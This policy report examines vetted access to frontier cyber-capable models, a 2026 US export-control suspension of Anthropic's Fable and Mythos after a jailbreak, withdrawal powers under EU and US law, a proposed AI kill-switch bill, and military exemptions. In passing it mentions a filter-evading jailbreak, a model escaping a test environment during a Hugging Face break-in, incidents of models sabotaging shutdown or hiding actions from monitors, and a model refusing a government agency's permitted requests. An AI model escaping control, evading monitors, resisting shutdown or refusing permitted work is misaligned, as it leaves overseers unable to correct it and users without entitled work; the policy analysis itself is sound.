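On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, an attack could harm more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity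 program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later, members could upgrade to Mythos 5 for less than half the price. Three days after that, Anthropic suspended access in response to a US government order. It restored access first to a set of American organisations that the government had approved. On 30 June, it was still working with officials on readmitting the others.

The government now routinely helps choose members. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (October version) states that the company reviews every applicant for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". That wording does not make clear whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without new approval for current models.

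In June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, though it objected to the process, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

The biology tier took longer than Anthropic had planned. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join "in the coming weeks". They would get the model without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cyber filters on. By September, Anthropic had set up the programme with the US government but still expected to open enrolment "soon". Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

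Separating the subjects is sensible because a vaccine researcher doesn't need help with hacking. The biology filters likewise still apply to members of the cyber programme. OpenAI requires applicants to its own biology programme to have a research purpose that fits their institution, whereas individuals can join either company's cyber programme. The stricter rule suits biology, where admitting the wrong applicant could cause irreversible harm.

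### Who got Astra's full abilities?

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added tiers in the spring for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By 3 September it covered 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement bodies.

Only a small group of "alpha testers" got Astra's full abilities at launch. OpenAI declined to name them, but Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow.

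By late November, Blue reduced Astra's refusals only for people whose organisation was also approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher could therefore get fewer refusals from the cheaper GPT-6 Sol but not from Astra.

Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about who has access, and more willing to grant it. It named its first partners, and its lowest tier now offers even Mythos 5.2 to individual researchers and aims to decide on each application within two days. OpenAI has been more cautious with Astra, which is reasonable for a model it rates Critical, but it hasn't named its testers, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right ones.

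### Does a head start help defenders?

Giving defenders a head start works only if they can find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them before attackers have a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

In less than two months, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic gave no matching figure for repairs in its June announcement, and it identified checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Similarly, OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, and that OpenAI was still working with others to fix them.

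Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finds 1,000 serious flaws in one company's software, and the company can repair 20 a week. If attackers get a similar model after six months, the company will have repaired 520 flaws and 480 will remain. If they get one after a year, the company will have repaired them all. Running Heron until it finds another 1,000 flaws wouldn't speed up the repairs, and the growing list would be worth stealing. Hiring more people to check and install repairs would help more.

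Fixing software flaws doesn't necessarily require the restricted model. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, a product running on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It also cited a joint report in which three security organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers using AI would move faster than defenders could patch.

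A published repair can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. The ExploitBench test gives the model both the flawed code and the repair. Astra got a perfect score, though it may have seen some of the flaws in training. A head start therefore most helps organisations that install updates quickly, and may do little for a water company whose old equipment is rarely updated.

On this evidence, giving defenders the model first is better than giving it to everyone at once, because even a partial repair effort removes some targets. But the evidence doesn't show that a few months are enough, and a developer that wants to use the head start well should pay for repairs as well as searches for flaws. Anthropic seems to agree, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding them to fixing them.

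### Insiders, favourites and gatekeepers

A vetted user can be dishonest or have their password stolen. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and Astra's system card lists compromised trusted identities among the threats. OpenAI now requires individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25.

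These measures work better against thieves than against insiders. If each of Glasswing's 200 or so members filled 25 seats, 5,000 people could use Mythos with the fewest restrictions. If one in a thousand of them were corrupt, that would be five people. Only monitoring is likely to catch them, because each would have a real job, a valid login and a plausible reason to ask about attacks.

Another objection is that these programmes favour large American organisations. All eleven of Glasswing's named outside partners are based in the United States, and SecurityBrief Asia listed Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, NVIDIA and Oracle among the first supporters of OpenAI's programme. Starting with such companies makes sense because a repair to a widely used browser or operating system also protects a clinic in Nairobi, though it doesn't protect software that only the clinic uses.

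Both companies have responded to the complaint that their programmes favour large American organisations. Anthropic's June expansion reached well beyond the United States. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. OpenAI's commitment does a lot to address the concern about favouring large organisations but less to address the concern about favouring American ones, because the money goes to the United States first and to partner countries later.

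The objection about who chooses the users is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the programmes as a new centre of power, where AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm that gets Mythos has an advantage over one that doesn't. The companies also profit from admitting users, and Fortune reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

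OpenAI says a contract or purchase can't guarantee access. Anthropic publishes some of its reasons for refusal, including the risk that a government could force a member to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules help, but each company still applies them to its own customers. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could at least hear appeals and would have no sales target.

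### How fast the vetted group grows

| Date in 2026 | Programme | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing | 11 named outside partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations, including about 150 newly invited |
| 3 September | OpenAI's Daybreak, both tiers | 2,000 organisations and workspaces |
| 6 October | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Mythos 5.1 open to applications; no total given |

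Glasswing grew about fourfold in eight weeks. Anthropic expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber abilities, which is at least a thousand times Glasswing's June membership. The Daybreak figure isn't directly comparable, because most of the members counted in September could not yet use Astra with reduced safeguards.

As the programmes have grown, what users can do with their access has also changed. In April, Glasswing members got Mythos Preview for work that included break-in tests. People with Defense Access now get a newer Mythos, but filters still block exploit development. The tiers let Anthropic admit many more people without giving them all the same abilities, provided the filters between tiers work more reliably than the public ones sometimes have.

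The companies can also spread the benefits without letting more people prompt the model. In August, Anthropic began building Mythos into security tools that defenders already use. This is the safer way to expand, because a hospital can get its security flaws fixed without anyone there being able to ask the model for an attack.

Expanding a programme is reasonable when people have repaired the worst flaws or when rivals already sell the same ability. But in their announcements, the companies describe the need for more defenders without setting a measurable condition for admitting them, such as the share of known flaws repaired. Without such a condition, a programme that starts with 50 carefully chosen organisations can grow into something close to a public release with an identity check.

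## Can a government order a model withdrawn?

A government can, in practice, force a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable stayed off the market for more than two weeks. It is much less clear whether American law permits this, because officials used export controls, which are better suited to goods and technical files that cross a border than to a service that runs on a company's own computers.

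The order restricted the use of two finished models but left Anthropic free to train them further or build stronger ones, which is the reverse of a training halt.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Within days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable's filters. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the finding.

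David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

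Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The ban, set out in a letter that reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

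Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its older models, including Opus 4.8. A passport check at login wouldn't have been enough to sort users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that requests also arrive through other companies' software and from automated agents, so a foreign employee may be using the model indirectly.

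Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report that Kim (2026) summarises in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Lutnick did not explain what those services would do with the models.

### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the government's evidence, standard and procedure. It reported that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that it seemed to consist of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that no developer can rule out every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing models because of one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments,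 but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about this jailbreak, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but the government has offered little evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers gave it little reason to keep the model off the market.

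Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders for no good reason, Bracy reports.

Some critics suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the government reportedly planned no similar order against rivals with comparable models. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a developer keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Girnus has a point about the marketing, but a company that warns honestly about a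 model shouldn't be easier to punish than one that keeps quiet. Kessler said the process for such letters did not require a review by other departments, and none took place, which makes the suspicion of a grudge harder to dismiss.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained suspended, according to MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with an extra classifier.

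Lutnick's final letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change" (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), a condition broad enough to cover almost anything.

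Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. Before broadly releasing models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will let officials test both the models and their safeguards. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, give them threat reports before publication, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for all developers.

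Anthropic gave the government an early look at its next models and some influence over their release, but none of these commitments requires it to limit or slow training.

The settlement also suggests that a full withdrawal was unnecessary. Anthropic trained the new classifier in under three weeks, and in the meantime it could perhaps have blocked a wider range of programming requests while keeping Fable available for everything else. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies for them, and the events of June are a good example.

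### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but an order of this breadth was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

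Export law is hard to apply to a hosted model because nothing obvious leaves the country. When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt and gets an answer, the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

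The government's best reply is that a foreign rival could gain much of a model's ability without its weights by training on enough of its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies a precedent that weakens this argument. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with Fable a controlled release.

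Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build attack tools. This is more convincing, but it supports blocking only those answers. It would justify blocking the whole model only if the filters could not be trusted, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The two legal provisions cited in the letter don't settle the matter either. One covers military intelligence users in named countries, so it doesn't easily explain a ban on Canadians. The other is broader, allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but it still applies only when there is an export. The department therefore has a weak case for restricting ordinary customers and a much stronger one for restricting anyone who receives the weights.

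The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court with much less to decide.

Even if their legal basis were firm, export controls would be a poor way to withdraw a halted model. They removed Fable from American users only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked nationality could have complied with the same letter and kept selling to Americans. Restricting only foreign users might make sense if the worry is foreign spies, but it would do little about a model that breaks into systems without being told to, or one that speeds up AI research, since staff at American companies can use it for that too.

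The controls can also hinder repairs. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign employees may shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The June order may have slowed development in that one respect, though only by accident.

### Which powers reach training?

| Power | Training | Use by customers | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Only indirectly, through limits on foreign staff | Yes, for foreign nationals | Yes, against Anthropic in June 2026 |
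| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Voluntary government access before release | Yes, in part |
| EU AI Act | No express power to stop it | Yes, in the EU | No known withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, by the developer's own judgement | Yes, by the developer's own judgement | No known withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Only through the developer's published policy | Only through the developer's published policy | A watchdog alleged a breach, which OpenAI denied |
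| New York's RAISE Act | Only through the developer's published policy | Only through the developer's published policy | Not in force until January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Not directly | Yes, after certain incidents | No |

The executive order issued ten days before Lutnick's letter, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead asks officials to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help choose those partners.

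The order also says that nothing in that part of it authorises compulsory licensing for developing or releasing models. This doesn't cancel powers that agencies have under other laws, so Lutnick's letter did not strictly contradict it. But a company that read the order on 2 June would hardly have expected to need a licence by 12 June. The scheme has since become less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's path. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, before the scheme was complete.

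### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest power of this kind. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is formally a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

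The Act's definitions, written for AI systems, distinguish a withdrawal, which prevents further supply, from a recall, which takes the product back or disables it for those who already have it. What happened to Fable in June would therefore have been both a withdrawal and a recall.

European officials can also move gradually, which Lutnick did not try to do in his letter. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, open a structured dialogue with the provider and, if the provider offers adequate safeguards, make that offer binding. It can also require the provider to reduce risks while the model stays on the market. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have forced a withdrawal so far.

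An order under Article 93 would apply only to the European market, so a developer in California could still let Americans and its own engineers use the model. The article also doesn't expressly let the Commission stop a training run. The Commission could try to do so through its power to demand risk reduction, but a developer would probably argue that the Commission has no authority over an unreleased model.

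The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act, partly fills the second gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must act before proceeding, and the listed measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code applies the same test of acceptable risk to training and use. This doesn't fully solve the problem of the halted model, because the developer decides what is acceptable and can reach different answers for training and use.

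### California and New York

Neither state's law lets officials take a model off the market because it is dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The duty to follow the framework gives a company's promise some legal force. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, publishes a policy to stop training and selling Heron if it can design a new pathogen. If a test shows that Heron can do this and the developer keeps training or selling it, California could seek a penalty. If the policy covers only training, the developer can keep selling Heron without violating the policy. The developer can also change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons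 for the change.

In the first public dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law when it launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported. The possible fines ran to millions of dollars, an amount unlikely to determine whether a large company sells a model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban was the only part of either law that would have directly stopped a sale, and it would not have restricted training. From 1 January 2027, the amended law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

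### The proposed kill switch

A bill in Congress would create the shutdown power that officials had to improvise in June. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", in which a model sabotaged a shutdown, hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursued a goal nobody intended, or did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

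The procedure is far better than the one in June. The response must be proportionate, and the department must consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and report to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights so investigators could examine the model afterwards.

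But the bill covers models that misbehave, not capability alone. It would not have covered Fable in June, because a user's jailbreak isn't on its list of incidents, or Astra in August, when OpenAI had only test results. It is unclear whether it would cover even the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test that the model then escaped. The department would have to argue that a test stops being structured once the model leaves the controlled environment.

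The bill might also miss new models. It applies to a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Under a literal reading, a model launched in June would have no earnings from the year before and might not be covered until January. The bill requires the department to update the definitions by rule, and the department should correct this problem when it does.

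Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. If Heron earned $50 million a day, its developer could pay the penalty and still make money, so the more important threat is that the Attorney General could go to court to enforce the order.

The bill doesn't mention training runs, but a broad enough order could interrupt one. Each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning is inference, so an order to stop all inference, including inside the company, would stop that training too. It would not stop the developer from pretraining Heron's successor.

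### The November lawsuit

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the technology.

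An injunction granting that request would stop the companies from building stronger models but leave them free to sell those they had already built, including Astra and Fable. This would be odd under a law about business practices, because selling a dangerous product is more obviously a business practice than training one in private. The plaintiffs could reasonably answer that the models they fear most don't exist yet.

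## Should military and intelligence agencies be exempt?

In June 2026, some US federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 while the public was still waiting for Fable. A government that withdraws a model from everyone else may want to keep using it. Under a training halt, its military and intelligence agencies would probably ask for a national security exemption.

Military and intelligence agencies should not be fully exempt. It can be sensible to let them use a halted model to defend their own networks, but letting them train it further would end the halt where outsiders are least able to inspect the work.

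### Four options

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, set off a halt because it can break into well-protected computer systems. A government could treat its own agencies in any of these ways:

| Option | What a defence ministry may do with Heron | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Anything lawful, including attacks on other countries' systems | Allowed |
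| Defensive use only | Find and repair flaws in systems it has to protect | Stopped |
| Same limits as everyone else | Whatever a vetted bank may do, behind the same filters and monitoring | Stopped |
| No use | Nothing; it shuts down its copies | Stopped |

Defensive use is hard to separate from attack, because Heron finds a flaw in the same way whether the ministry means to repair it or exploit it. A defensive-use rule would therefore have to govern what officials do after finding a flaw, for instance by making them report it to the software's maker. American officials already decide whether to report flaws through a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but it allows them to keep a flaw secret and use it for spying, so a defensive-use rule would have to be stricter.

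Holding military and intelligence agencies to the same limits as everyone else is also hard, because a developer usually can't see into a classified network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the monitoring on Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitoring can't block anything. A defence ministry under the same limits as a bank would need working filters and someone with a security clearance to check them.

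### The case on each side

Supporters of an exemption usually argue first that if a hostile intelligence service has a model as good as Heron, switching Heron off at home doesn't make anyone safer. This is a good reason to allow some use, but a much weaker reason to allow further training. The existing Heron can already search for flaws, whereas a secret programme to improve it would give the rival a reason to run one too.

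Supporters also argue that defence needs the best tools available. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said relying on a single model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier" would put troops at a disadvantage. Military networks are obvious targets, and a government would be blamed for leaving them vulnerable while it debated the ethics of using Heron. But this argument supports using Heron to repair those networks far more strongly than it supports using Heron to choose bombing targets.

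The third argument is that a classified network is a safer place to keep a dangerous model than a company's data centre. Such a network often has no connection to the public internet, and its users have passed background checks. RAND's warning about state hackers supports this argument, which should count when a government decides who holds the model's weights but doesn't settle who should run the model.

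Intelligence agencies also sometimes fail to keep their secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Heron could produce many such tools, and each would be easier to steal than Heron itself.

The first argument against an exemption is that it would permit some of the uses that safety thresholds are meant to guard against. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity reflects the fear that someone will break into military or industrial systems, which a military cyber command does deliberately. If the halt began because Heron acted beyond its instructions, weapons and intelligence systems would be among the worst places to find out whether the problem had gone away.

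Outsiders also could not check what an exempt agency was doing. When a company sells Heron to the public, customers, journalists and rival researchers test it every day, but a classified user has only its own inspectors and perhaps a few legislators. If two countries agree to a halt and each exempts its military, neither can tell whether the other is repairing its networks or training a successor, and a cautious general will assume it is training a successor.

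Any exemption for military and intelligence agencies should therefore depend on what triggered the halt. After a cyber finding, defensive use under close monitoring is reasonable. After a finding that Heron can automate AI research, a military laboratory should face the same ban as the developer's own staff, because it can run the same research loop. After signs of misalignment, military use with tools should stop until someone understands the cause. None of these cases justifies exempting the agencies from the halt on training.

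### Exemptions already in law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The Act's recitals explain that a system with both military and civilian purposes stays within its scope. A military system also comes under the Act if somebody later uses it for ordinary policing.

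If the European Commission had Heron withdrawn under Article 93, the power described in the previous section, the public would lose access to it, but an army could keep running a version used only for defence. It is less clear what would happen if a developer supplied a bare model only to armies, because the Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Governments would probably resist any attempt to apply the Act to such a model, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

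No US federal law requires a training halt, so there is no federal exemption from one. Some related rules leave national security out. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that fails to meet minimum safeguards, but it does not cover AI in national security systems. California's SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer's safety framework under that law doesn't have to address the Pentagon's lawful use of its model.

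A contract can create an exemption even if no statute does. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company's promise to stop using a halted model is generally not a law, so unless the contract provided otherwise, the Pentagon could argue that it was free to keep using Heron after the developer had withdrawn it from everyone else. This argument follows from the wording but appears to be untested.

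International texts contain similar exemptions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI covers only the "non-military domain". Neither document was written to stop training, so these exclusions do little to undermine their purpose.

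The same exclusion would be far more damaging in a treaty meant to enforce a halt. MIRI's draft agreement would cap the computation used in training, and the AI Futures Project proposes checking that chips do only inference. Neither measure would be very effective if a defence ministry could close its data centres to inspectors.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute over Claude with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is the best available test of whether a developer can hold a government customer to limits. Claude had not triggered a training halt at the time.

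US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

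Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice. Its better argument was about who decides which uses are allowed. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that there was a considerable grey area around both limits and that negotiating individual uses with a supplier was unworkable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

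On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, a step that would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

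Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both allowed the Pentagon up to six months to switch. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

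### Two courts disagree

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's actions in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no evidence that it would sabotage its own model. Her ruling struck down the punishment but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

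The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

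Lin's ruling is more convincing about the company's ability to interfere. It was undisputed in her court that Anthropic could not change or shut down a deployed model. But the appeals court's worry has some basis, because refusals learned in training remain in the model after deployment. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help the agency get a suitable version. The Pentagon could catch much of this problem before an operation, since it tests each new Claude model before approving it.

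Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

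### The use that continued

The military kept using Claude after Trump told it to stop. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, called the integration deep, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven was still using Claude after the ban to help identify and rank targets in the American campaign in Iran.

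In early March, Hegseth's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, so some classified systems apparently still relied on Claude. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after the deadline was set, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre.

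Meanwhile, news reports in April described other parts of the government, the National Security Agency and NASA, starting to use Mythos. By June, agencies wanted the model but had no clear White House guidance on whether they could use it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Lin's injunction had lifted the general ban by then, so this was not necessarily defiance, but it does suggest that a government has difficulty giving up a model its staff find useful.

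### What can a developer refuse?

A developer can refuse to sign, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company but did not do so, and neither court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits.

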